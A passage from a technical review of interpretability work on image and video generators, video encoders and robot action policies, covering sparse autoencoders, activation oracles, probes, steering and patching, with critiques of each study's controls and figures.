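These counts include bellies and armpits, which made up more of the original detections than breasts and genitals did. A method that returned a blank image would score zero, so the counts don't show whether the pictures still match the rest of their prompts. A safety team would also want to know whether a reworded prompt brings the concept back. Because the edit happens while the model runs, anyone with the weights can leave it out.

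Suppressing a horse or motorcycle sometimes led the model to draw a person with roughly the same outline, as one would expect if the layout was already fixed. When a green truck was removed, green remained in the background. One feature ranked among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, so removing one animal can affect the others.

Styles were harder to remove. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened the Van Gogh or cyberpunk style but did not restore an ordinary photograph. A rule that excludes features active on more than 90% of prompts may be part of the cause, since a style affects the whole picture. Removal worked better on the prompts used to choose the features, which suggests that the features were partly specific to those prompts.

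The choice of features also depends on the starting noise. Repeating the selection with different random seeds gave sets with an overlap of 0.53, so about seven of the ten features recurred. Averaging over several seeds, as Lei and Yao do, is sensible.

### Finding what a generator leaves out

Removal starts from a concept someone wants gone. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, look for concepts that a generator already omits. They treat the generator as a black box and put the SAE on DINOv2, with 32,000 directions. They give the captions of real photographs to the generator, then compare each feature's average activation on the generated images, m_gen, with its average on the photographs, m_real:

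δ = 1 / (1 + exp(m_real − m_gen))

A value of 0.5 means no difference. They call a concept suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Across four generators, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, the suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

This is a good use of an SAE, because nobody would have thought to label DVD discs in advance. But the results need checking, since the caption may not have mentioned the bird feeder, or DINOv2 may respond differently to generated textures. The threshold of 0.1 also requires the averages to differ by at least 2.2. Taken literally, the definition can never mark a feature as suppressed if its average on real photographs is below 2.2, even if the generator never draws the corresponding concept, so it would be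 most likely to miss rare concepts.

### An activation oracle for a diffusion model

Researchers still have to name each SAE feature. In November 2026, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu trained what appears to be the first activation oracle for a diffusion model (*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*). They acknowledge that a month earlier Dahary and colleagues had used a language model to read a diffusion model's text tokens, with questions limited to images of one person.

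The model under study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, represents a 512 × 512 image as a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 tokens. Passing all of them to a language model would be slow, so a small convolutional network shrinks the grid to 8 × 8 and converts each of the 64 cells to a vector of the size Llama-3.1-8B uses. These vectors replace 64 placeholders in front of the question. Training adjusts this network and low-rank additions to Llama's weights (LoRA).

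For training data, Yamamoto and colleagues generated one image for each of 500,000 prompts and had a VLM write about five questions and answers per image. The questions cover both things the prompt stated and details it left open, such as the colour of the letter in an image made from "capital letter a". They discarded many questions that a language model could answer without seeing the prompt or the image. They trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28-step process, which took about nine days per oracle on one GPU. Each oracle worked best near its own step.

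The test used 1,000 new prompts. For comparison, a VLM with 11 billion parameters answered the same questions from the half-made image x̂₀. These are the accuracies at step 6:

| Information available | Details stated in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| VLM with the half-made image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
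| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The oracle beat the VLM at all three steps. Its accuracy stayed about the same on stated details and tended to improve on open ones as denoising progressed. It could read layout, lighting and viewpoint early, and it got better at colours, clothing and textures later. This agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that layout comes first.

### What the oracle's answers prove

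The gap between the oracle's results with the correct activations and with shuffled ones shows that the activations contain information about the particular image. It is less clear that x̂₀ lacks this information. The oracle was trained on 2.5 million answers about this generator's images, while the VLM was given no extra training and had probably seen few half-denoised images. Training the VLM on the same questions, with x̂₀ as its input, would show how much of the oracle's advantage comes from the activations rather than from its training.

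The oracle could also be identifying the prompt from the activations and then describing what Stable Diffusion usually draws for it. When Yamamoto and colleagues gave the VLM both the prompt and x̂₀, the oracle still did better on the open details, but the VLM hadn't learned what this generator usually draws. A stricter test would generate twenty images from one prompt with different starting noise. If the letter came out green in ten images and red in the other ten, an oracle that reads the image would tell them apart.

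A correct answer also doesn't show that the generator has already computed that the letter will be green. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the noisy image at step 6 and the prompt together determine the finished picture, so a capable oracle might infer the colour from information that the generator has not yet used to compute it. As with any probe, the generator may also never use the information that the oracle reads.

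The oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its correct ones, and it was wrong about a third of the open details at step 6, so an auditor should not rely on a single answer. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that low accuracy could mean either that the information is absent or that the oracle can't extract it.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Yamamoto and colleagues adjusted the generator with LoRA until the oracle gave a desired answer, such as "pencil" when asked about the medium. They then measured how often another model detected the attribute in new images, while limiting how far the images could differ on average from the originals. At the tightest limit, this method succeeded in 41% of cases, averaged over eight attributes. The same procedure succeeded in 16% when a VLM reading x̂₀ replaced the oracle, and Concept Sliders, an existing method that uses pairs of phrases, succeeded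 in 17%.

The oracle probably did not rely on accidental patterns in the activations, since changing them produced pencil drawings. The size of its lead over Concept Sliders is less certain. Yamamoto and colleagues tried Concept Sliders at only four strengths, and its success rate for watercolour jumped from 19% at the tightest limit to 100% at the next. An intermediate strength might have done much better within the tightest limit. At the two looser limits, the oracle's lead was smaller, with averages of 68% against 57% and 81% against 76%.

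The oracle can also help find the parts of the generator that produce an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each of 1,375 attention and MLP components changed the oracle's answer, for example from "red door" to "blue door". They then swapped the outputs of the highest-scoring components between the two runs at every step. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases and swapping 32 did so in 86%, compared with 8% and 13% for random components. About 2% of the components can therefore determine the attribute in most of the cases tested. This is compatible with the earlier finding that concepts are spread across the denoiser, because restoring one part at a time can miss effects that depend on several parts together.

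## Probing and steering video models

A model has to compare frames of a video to tell which way a ball is rolling, so motion is a good test of whether methods from text can trace something a model has to compute. The best-studied video models are encoders, which process a whole clip in one pass and so avoid the complication of denoising steps. Most of the work covers two families: V-JEPA, which was trained to predict its own representations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE, which was trained to reconstruct the hidden pixels.

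### Averaging over patches or keeping them

Before probing V-JEPA 2, a researcher has to choose between averaging a clip's 1,568 space-time tokens into one vector and keeping them separate.

Averaging over all tokens takes little compute, but it dilutes small objects. If a feature has a strength of 10 on the ball's tokens and zero elsewhere, and those tokens are 1.5% of the total, its average strength is only 0.15. Averaging also mixes objects, so the signals from two balls rolling in opposite directions can cancel out. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) measured the dilution in the video generator Wan 2.1, using simulated clips of a ball in flight under different strengths of gravity. A probe on the average of all tokens predicted gravity with an R² of 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Averaging only the tokens in a disk around the ball raised this to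 0.92. For the total momentum of two colliding balls, which depends on both balls, the average of all tokens did better (0.82 against 0.74).

Keeping the tokens preserves place and time, but a more flexible probe may work out an answer that the model has not. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared a linear probe and a small neural network, both on the average, with an attentive probe, which learns where to look among the separate tokens. Both tests below ask whether clips are physically plausible, and each figure is for the best layer:

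| Model and test | Linear, averaged | Neural network, averaged | Attentive, tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, Minimal Video Pairs | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE, IntPhys2 | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first test, which requires the right answer for both clips in a pair, and 17% on the second, which requires ranking both possible clips in a scene above both impossible ones. Replacing the linear probe produced most of the gain on the first test, where keeping the tokens added little, but keeping the tokens produced nearly all of the gain on the second. A low score from a linear probe on averaged tokens therefore has at least two possible causes, and running all three probes helps to distinguish them.

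### Where direction becomes readable

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, give the most detailed account of a video encoder so far. They used IntPhys, a set of matched clips in which an object either behaves normally or does something impossible, such as vanishing or changing shape. They trained a linear probe on averaged tokens at each layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 to distinguish possible from impossible clips. Accuracy stayed near 50% for the first third of the network, then jumped to 85–95%. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, so probing only the last layer would understate what the model had computed. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not do so reliably.

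Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at the same depth, while probes for counting objects or classifying ImageNet photographs showed no such jump. To investigate the change, Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 clips of a single ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from the jump onward. One likely reason is that a faster ball crosses more patches in a clip of fixed length, so a probe can estimate speed without information about the order in which the ball crossed them. Early layers contained some information about direction, but it was tied to particular places in the frame. From layer 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2, probes could read direction from a single patch, and probes trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

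Joseph and colleagues also found that they could decode acceleration as early as velocity, and concluded that the model does not derive one from the other. Their clips cannot show this, because every ball in the acceleration set starts at rest and speeds up at a constant rate, which makes its average speed proportional to its acceleration. A probe for acceleration might therefore be reading average speed.

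Direction and the possible-or-impossible judgement become readable at the same depth, but their probes use nearly perpendicular subspaces. The average angles between the motion and IntPhys subspaces were 69° to 83°, with no more overlap than random subspaces of the same size would have. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the judgement does not reuse the representation of direction. The angles rule out a simple linear readout of direction, but the model could still use direction to reach the judgement, because a layer can read direction from one subspace and write the judgement to another.

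An experiment on attention helps more with this question. In the layers around the jump, Joseph and colleagues set attention between nearby tokens to zero and rescaled the rest:

| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

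Removing both kinds of local attention nearly destroyed the information about direction but barely affected ImageNet classification. Either kind alone was almost enough to preserve direction, so testing them separately would again make both look unimportant. Removing attention within seven patches left direction at 0.93 but reduced the judgement to 62.2%. The judgement therefore depends on something that a probe for direction does not need. This is better evidence than the angles that the two physical tasks differ.

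None of this shows that V-JEPA 2 learned physics in particular. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) trained a JEPA on fluid flows, along with several comparison models. Two of the comparison models were never trained on real physics, yet probes recovered fluid quantities from them at least as well as from the JEPA.

### Changing the direction of motion

Each of Joseph and colleagues' direction probes outputs two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle, because a single linear quantity cannot represent an angle properly. On a scale from 0 to 360, the directions 359° and 1° lie at opposite ends even though they are almost the same. Cosine alone cannot distinguish 60° from 300°, since both have a cosine of 0.5. Together, cosine and sine give every direction its own point on a circle, with right at (1, 0), up at (0, 1) and left at (−1, 0), so similar directions have nearby points. Joseph and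 colleagues also found MLP neurons at layer 8 that each responded most to one direction, and these directions were spread around the full circle.

When Joseph and colleagues removed the two dimensions that a probe used to read direction, a new probe could still read it from the rest of the activation. They repeated this until little information about direction remained, which meant removing about 40–50 dimensions at layer 8 and up to 80 near the output. They then edited activations so that some or all of these probes would output a chosen direction. The error was more than 80° when they edited along one probe and below 0.5° when they edited along all of them.

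The second figure overstates the edit's success, because the edit solves for the activation that makes those same probes give the chosen answer. As a stricter test, Joseph and colleagues trained a separate probe on other clips. Its error was 82.9° without any edit, stayed above 50° after editing along one to five probes, and fell to 11.9° with 20 probes.

Redundancy would produce this pattern. Suppose a model stores direction in 20 equally strong copies, and a new probe averages them. Changing one copy from "right" to "up" moves the average to (0.95, 0.05), an angle of 3°, which leaves an error of 87°. Changing ten copies reduces the error to 45°, and changing all 20 removes it.

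This looks like the clearest break with text, where a single direction can often control even refusal. But much of the contrast may come from the method. The refusal direction is a difference of averages, whereas Joseph and colleagues steered along probe weights, and a probe can read one copy while ignoring the others. A difference of averages would change every copy at once. Let μ_right and μ_up be the average activations for balls rolling right and up. For any linear probe f,

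f(x + μ_up − μ_right) = f(x) + f(μ_up) − f(μ_right)

If the probe classifies x and both averages correctly, its output will now be "up", however many copies there are. Turning a ball that rolls left would need a different vector, μ_up − μ_left, so no fixed vector works for every clip. This is a real difference from refusal, and it follows from directions of motion lying on a circle. Steering may not need dozens of dimensions, though, and this baseline would be an easy way to test that.

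Steering a language model changes what it writes, while in this experiment only a probe's reading of layer 8 changed. V-JEPA 2 has a predictor network that estimates the representations of hidden or future patches. Giving the predictor the edited activations and checking where it predicts the ball will go next would test whether the model uses the direction.

### Steering VideoMAE's judgement of plausibility

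Three months later, Alam (2026) reported in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* that one direction was enough to steer physics in a small VideoMAE. Alam trained a linear probe on layer 5 that separated possible from impossible IntPhys clips with 70.1% accuracy. The concept vector v is the probe's weight vector rescaled to length one. Adding 5v to every token made the probe classify every test clip as impossible, and subtracting 5v made it classify every clip as possible.

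The two studies are compatible because they steered different properties (plausibility in one, direction in the other) and measured success differently. Alam measured success with the same probe whose weights supplied the steering vector. Adding αv to every token raises that probe's score by exactly α‖w‖, so a large enough α must produce the desired answer whether or not the edit affects the rest of the model. Joseph and colleagues' edit along a single probe would presumably pass this test too, but it failed when they measured it with other probes.

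Alam also reports that the effect disappears when the edit comes after layer 5, and takes this as evidence that the representation of physics is localised there. But the probe reads layer 5, so a later edit cannot affect its result. A probe on layer 0 was nearly as accurate (69.8%), so there was little sign of a jump in accuracy between the two layers. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because their effect had to pass through part of the network before reaching the probe, but they still need a random vector of the same length as a control. Alam suggests decoding the edited activations into video as future work, which would show whether the edit changes the model's output.

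### What probes find in video generators

Researchers know much less about video generators than about encoders. Joseph and colleagues left out diffusion models because these models spread their computation over many steps. Most work since then shows only what information probes can decode.

Much of this work is about whether video generators represent physical plausibility. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators' sampling process backwards from real clips to recover activations at each step. Linear probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input judged plausibility no better than chance. Probes on activations averaged 81.3% accuracy across the layers of a small version of Wan and 71.4% across those of V-JEPA 2. Averaging puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage. For example, if a third of its layers scored 50% and the rest 85%,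 its average would be 73%. Wan's best layer reached 88.9%, close to the accuracy that Joseph and colleagues found in V-JEPA 2's better layers. Punzo and colleagues found the opposite ranking using attentive probes on Minimal Video Pairs, with 83.0% accuracy for the generator LTX-Video and 95.0% for V-JEPA.

Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer of Wan at a time and measured how much their probes' plausibility score for the resulting video dropped. Noise in layers 3 to 5 of 30 lowered the score most, but the probes were most accurate around layer 22. Probe accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to which layer to edit.

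Kneifl and colleagues measured physical quantities instead of plausibility. They added noise to simulated clips and ran one denoising pass in Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. In the first two, probes on the network's activations could read speed and direction even when the noise was so strong that probes on the input performed at chance. The information must still have been in the input, so the network had extracted it by combining many tokens. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, the model's own estimate of the clean result at that step.

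The disks around the ball also make direction easier to decode, because they follow the ball's true path and the positions of the chosen tokens can themselves reveal which way it went. When Kneifl and colleagues moved a disk along a mirrored path with no ball in it, probes could still decode some information about direction. Repeating the test with the real disks on clips of pure noise would measure how much information about direction comes from the token positions alone.

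When the floor, object or viewpoint changed, the probes' raw predictions were usually poor (a median R² of 0.16), although they still rose and fell with the true values. Refitting only the scale and offset on ten new clips raised the median R² to 0.88 in Wan and 0.91 in CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 in Open-Sora. A probe therefore needs at least to be recalibrated before it is used on a new kind of scene.

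Kneifl and colleagues then changed the generated videos. They trained a probe with separate weights for each token position and, early in generation, moved each token's activation part of the way towards the probe's weights for its position. They tested this on starting noise that normally made a ball roll left. In all three models, the edit made the ball roll right more often than a prompt asking for rightward motion, which worked in 30% of cases for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Adding one averaged vector to all tokens did not work.

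This is stronger evidence than either encoder study provides, because the edit changed the model's output. It is less clear that the edit represents direction. The balls start near the centre, so those rolling right end up on the right, and weights tied to positions could encode where the ball is in the last frames instead of which way it is rolling. Starting the balls elsewhere would help to distinguish the two. As a control, Kneifl and colleagues pushed left-rolling balls further left, and none reversed. A random edit of the same size would better show whether disruption alone can reverse a ball.

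*Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps* (Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava, 2025) found that the early denoising steps mainly determine motion and the later ones appearance, so it makes sense to edit motion early. The prompt's verb controls only part of the motion. When *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) set the verb's representation to zero throughout Wan 2.1's text attention, the motions for "push" and "bite" became much weaker, but the motion for "punch" did not.

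### Sparse autoencoders and consistency between frames

An SAE trained on video tokens usually processes each token independently, so a feature can flicker even when the scene hardly changes. Suppose an SAE keeps only the 64 highest-scoring features, and the cut-off is 0.60 in two consecutive frames. A "hand" feature that scores 0.61 in the first frame and 0.59 in the second will switch off, although the hand is still there.

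Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on 10,000 clips of people handling objects. Their main measure is the correlation between a feature's activations in consecutive frames. To raise it, they adapted a loss from text SAEs, where it compares neighbouring tokens:

L = −log [exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zⱼ)/τ)]

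Here zₜ and zₜ₊₁ are the feature activations at the same place in consecutive frames, s is cosine similarity, j runs over the patches in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates the matching patch from the others. Some versions also divide the dictionary into a broad group and a detailed one, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the action shown:

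| Representation | Consistency between frames | Variation explained | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.435 | – | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.277 | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Temporal loss | 0.299 | 32.0% | 20.2% |
| Temporal loss and groups, tuned for consistency | 0.462 | 28.1% | 20.0% |

The temporal loss alone recovers little of the lost consistency and makes reconstruction considerably worse. The tuned version recovers all of the consistency but explains less than a third of the variation. It is even steadier than the activations it describes, which is not obviously an improvement, since a feature that stays on after the hand has left the patch is wrong. The loss encourages this error because it compares the same place in both frames and does not follow the hand. On a dataset with more camera movement, the temporal loss helped, but action accuracy was still lower than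 with the original activations (30.5% against 33.3%).

These figures come from DINOv2, an image encoder applied to each frame separately. On VideoMAE, which was trained on video, the temporal loss made little difference to action accuracy. The temporal loss is worth using to follow a feature through a clip with an image encoder, and SAEs for robot policies use similar losses. For other purposes, a standard SAE is the better starting point.

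Dokme and Vishwanath also found that Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score depends on which encoder is used to measure the similarity between clips. VideoMAE's features scored 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36 when each encoder was used to measure similarity for its own features. When CLIP was used for both, both scored about 0.68. The score can therefore compare SAEs on one encoder, but not different encoders when similarity is measured differently for each.

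### Removing concepts from generated videos

Wang, Li and colleagues wrote in *EraseSAE* (September 2026) that no earlier work had investigated SAEs in text-to-video models. Their SAE uses convolutions, so it processes neighbouring patches together. It has one set of features for the general scene and another for the concepts to remove, with certain features assigned to each concept before training. The training labels come from the generator's attention to the concept's name. This makes the SAE closer to a supervised detector than to a tool for discovering unknown features.

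Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using it to remove nudity from HunyuanVideo's output. A detector measured how often nudity remained, and SSIM measured similarity to the unedited video:

| Method | Nudity rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.1% | – |
| Subtract the concept's features | 51.3% | 62.3 |
| Set all activations in the concept's region to zero | 6.6% | 53.5 |
| Guide only that region away from the concept | 7.1% | 65.7 |

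The last method uses the SAE only to produce a mask M of where the concept is. The generator then makes two noise estimates, ε_p for the original prompt and ε_n for a safe alternative, and combines them with a strength s:

ε = ε_p − s(ε_p − ε_n)M

The SAE therefore worked well for locating the concept but poorly for removing it. A stronger subtraction might have worked better, since Lei and Yao multiplied their subtraction by at least five when removing concepts from images.

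It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes to the successful method. An ordinary linear SAE in the same procedure already reduced the rate to 12.8%, so much of the improvement came from the guidance. The most informative comparison would use the generator's attention map, which supplied the SAE's training labels, directly as the mask without an SAE.

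## Explaining and steering robot policies

Edits to a video encoder are hard to judge because the encoder outputs only vectors. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy controls a robot, so a researcher can edit an activation and watch how the arm moves. But each movement also changes the next camera images, which makes an explanation of the policy's behavior harder to check than an explanation of a model's single answer.

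### How a policy produces movement

Most VLA policies build on a VLM and differ in how they turn its activations into movement. OpenVLA represents each action as seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position and rotation and whether it is open. It outputs each number as a token that stands for one of 256 bins. A variant, OpenVLA-OFT, uses regression to output the numbers directly, for eight time steps at once.

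π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a second transformer called the action expert, which reads the VLM's activations and plans 50 time steps at once. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The plan starts as random noise ε, and in each of ten steps the expert estimates which way to move it. If the estimates are v₁ to v₁₀, the finished plan is

a = ε + (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10

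GR00T N1.5, a policy for humanoid robots, uses a diffusion transformer in much the same way. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues give this mixture of designs as one reason findings about language models do not transfer trivially to VLA policies.

A researcher can measure how much an edit changes the next action without running the robot, but this is a poor guide to what the robot will do. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a changed action may be noise or may matter, and that a meaningful outcome, such as a bowl on a plate, takes many correct steps. If an edit had a 1% chance of spoiling each action and the robot could never recover, it would finish a 300-step task only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Real policies recover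 from many errors, so researchers have to run the whole episode, on hardware or in a simulator, to learn how an edit affects the outcome. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks.

### Changing speed, height and grip

The first steering experiments used single MLP neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) took the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream and projected it onto the model's vocabulary, as the logit lens does with activations. Although π0, the predecessor of π0.5, outputs only actions, about as many of its neurons had recognisable word patterns as in the VLM it came from. Neurons in a policy that outputs no text can therefore still be interpreted through words, at least in the part it inherits from a VLM.

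They then chose 10 or 20 neurons whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value. In simulation, "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 28% farther than "slow" ones on average. The standardised effects ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the effect was near zero or slightly reversed.

On a real UR5 arm, activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the shortest movements. Both worked better than adding the word to the prompt or activating random neurons. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, possibly because the robot's normal movements were already high and fast.

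The height test ran the edited policy for ten episodes per condition. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited policy's actions, while the edited versions predicted actions from the same images. The speed test therefore shows that the edit shortened the predicted movements, but it doesn't show whether a slowed robot could still do its job.

Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, steered with an SAE instead. Their policy, Magma, contains the language model LLaMA-3-8B, so they used an SAE that other researchers had trained on layer 25 of the text model. They collected pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, and averaged the differences in SAE features. Adding this average during a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate kept the gripper open longer. Feature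 4909 dominated the effect, but steering it also activated many other features.

This is a striking case of transfer from text, but it covers one action in one task and lacks two controls. The first is a run in which the SAE reconstructs the activation without steering, because the edit replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which could itself disturb the gripper. The second is steering with a difference of average activations, which needs no SAE and might have worked as well.

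### When good reconstruction breaks the robot

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested how much damage a reconstruction does. They first posted the study in March 2026. An early version covered three models and about 25,000 episodes, and the current one covers six models and over 420,000 episodes.

π0.5's action expert has 50 action tokens, one for each time step it plans. Grant and colleagues trained one kind of SAE on the average of these 50 activations, and it explained over 95% of the variation. But when they wrote the rebuilt average back to all 50 positions, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. An SAE that processed each token separately kept it at 81.3%.

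A small example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose each token's activation has two numbers. The first is always 10, and the second is +1 if the gripper should be open at that moment and −1 if it should be closed. If half the tokens are of each kind, their average is (10, 0), which an SAE can reconstruct perfectly. Replacing each original token with this average gives a squared error of only 1/101 of the token's squared length, but removes all the information about when to close the gripper.

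Jin and colleagues cite the first version of the study for the conclusion that VLA policies need per-token SAEs. The current version makes this depend on the architecture:

| Policy | Success without an SAE | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
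| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers wrote the SAE's output back into the model. The paper states that all the averaged figures come from replacing the activation with its reconstruction. Yet in smaller matched tests, replacement left X-VLA with 3.3% success and GR00T with 2.0%, far below the figures in the table. Adding only the SAE's change to the original activation raised these to 100% and 82%. That method keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so high success with it is weak evidence of the SAE's quality. Repeating the whole table with both methods would show how much of the pattern depends on the architecture.

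Grant and colleagues also tried a temporal loss like the one Dokme and Vishwanath used for video, which rewards similar features at consecutive steps. Success was lower on all five policies than with ordinary per-token SAEs. The loss made features at neighbouring steps nearly identical (cosine similarity rose from 0.86 to 0.997), which probably erased the changes that mark the start of a grasp. Grant and colleagues tested only the default strength, so a weaker version might do better.

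Even without averaging, a robot can fail when SAE reconstruction is high. Jin and colleagues trained per-token SAEs on OpenVLA. At layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. At layer 31, the last layer, the SAE explained 99.5% and the success rate was 34.8%. On π0.5, the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer they tested, even where the SAE explained only 96% of the variation.

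They attribute OpenVLA's failure to its action tokens, because a small error can push a number into the wrong bin and these errors build up. The robot typically stopped moving, so the image stopped changing and nothing prompted it to start again. Grant and colleagues offer the same explanation, and OpenVLA-OFT's much better results support it. But only 3% of the dictionary at layer 16 was ever active. As in *D-Scope*, a few directions may account for almost all of the variation, while the policy relies on the other directions.

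The gap between reconstruction and behaviour also occurs in text models, but it is wider in robots because their errors accumulate from one action to the next. A language agent that takes hundreds of actions could have the same problem.

### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* whether a policy's features apply across tasks or belong to particular demonstrations. They trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and described when each feature was active, using measures such as the share of episodes in which it appeared, how often it switched on in those episodes, and how long it stayed on.

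Suppose a feature appears in 60 of 100 episodes and switches on twice in each, for a tenth of the time, whenever the gripper closes on something. It is probably a general grasping feature. A feature that stays on throughout one episode and is off in the other 99 probably reflects memorisation of that episode. Swann and colleagues labelled a sample of features by hand, then trained a classifier on these measures to sort the rest.

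Swann and colleagues found that the large majority of features were memorised. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while DROID, a larger and more varied robot dataset, produced more general features. Comparisons between datasets can mislead, though, because a feature for one particular mug will look general if the mug appears in every scene. They acknowledge that a dataset's make-up can cause features to be misclassified. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used four of their measures to compare VLA policies with models that also predict future images.

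The general features could also steer the robot in LIBERO, and their effects matched the features' names across tasks and scenes. Grant and colleagues report that SAE features have since steered which object π0.5 chose on real hardware when the prompt was empty. They also report that Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear probes to change both the grasp and the chosen object. So this kind of control doesn't require an SAE when labels are available.

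### Choosing features by events

Naming features by watching videos takes a long time, and a feature that is active during a grasp may not cause it. Jin and colleagues therefore start from the robot's movements. For each episode, they find the smallest set of moments where straight lines between the gripper's positions stay close to its actual path. These moments tend to fall where the movement changes, such as at a grasp or release. The researchers group similar moments into events, using the image, the robot's state and the time. They then rank features by how sharply their activation jumps, drops or spikes at an event.

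To test the ranking, they set one top feature at a time to zero and ran the robot. They compared this with features that were most active near events, features that were most active overall, and random features. The table gives the average change in success, in percentage points:

| Feature set to zero | OpenVLA, layer 31 | π0.5's VLM, layer 11 | π0.5's action expert, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
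| Changes at events | −19.2 | −2.7 | −81.2 |
| Most active near events | −4.2 | −2.2 | −96.4 |
| Most active overall | −4.5 | −2.8 | −96.4 |
| Random | +0.7 | −1.0 | −7.1 |

The event ranking clearly beat the simpler rankings on OpenVLA but had no such advantage on π0.5. Single features in π0.5's VLM hardly mattered, and in its action expert the most active features did at least as much damage as those the event ranking chose.

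When removing a feature breaks a policy, the failure is also weak evidence about what that feature represents. A feature that is always active contributes a nearly constant vector, and removing it may simply push the activation outside its normal range. Setting the feature to its average value would be a gentler test. Jin and colleagues also found that removing a feature chosen for one task hurt performance on other tasks about as much, so many of these features probably support movement in general.

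Changes that leave the robot working are more informative than changes that make it fail. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and a different feature added 7.2 cm on another task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. But the feature behind the 6.1 cm rise came from the random sample, not a ranking, so finding it did not require the search for events.

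Scaling features changed how close a real robot arm came to the correct chips in a task where it had to approach either red or yellow ones. Using steering to choose the colour reliably remains future work. Jin and colleagues limited the strength of these edits because stronger ones could cause large, dangerous movements.

### Replaying one task in another scene

Policies that succeed on over 90% of LIBERO tasks can fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether such policies find the object or repeat a path to where it stood in training. Steering a single feature in the usual scenes cannot distinguish the two. If the bowl always stood on the left, a feature for "bowl" is also a feature for "left", and amplifying it sends the arm to the same place whether the policy is finding the bowl or repeating a path.

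They therefore extended activation patching from a single answer to a whole episode. They recorded the activations of the action expert's last two layers while π0.5 carried out task A. Then they gave the robot scene B and the instruction for task B, and at every step overwrote the activations at all 50 action tokens with the recorded ones. They counted an episode as following task A if its actions pointed more in the direction of A's than of B's:

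| Policy | Follows task A, near-ties excluded | Follows task A, all included | Completes task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
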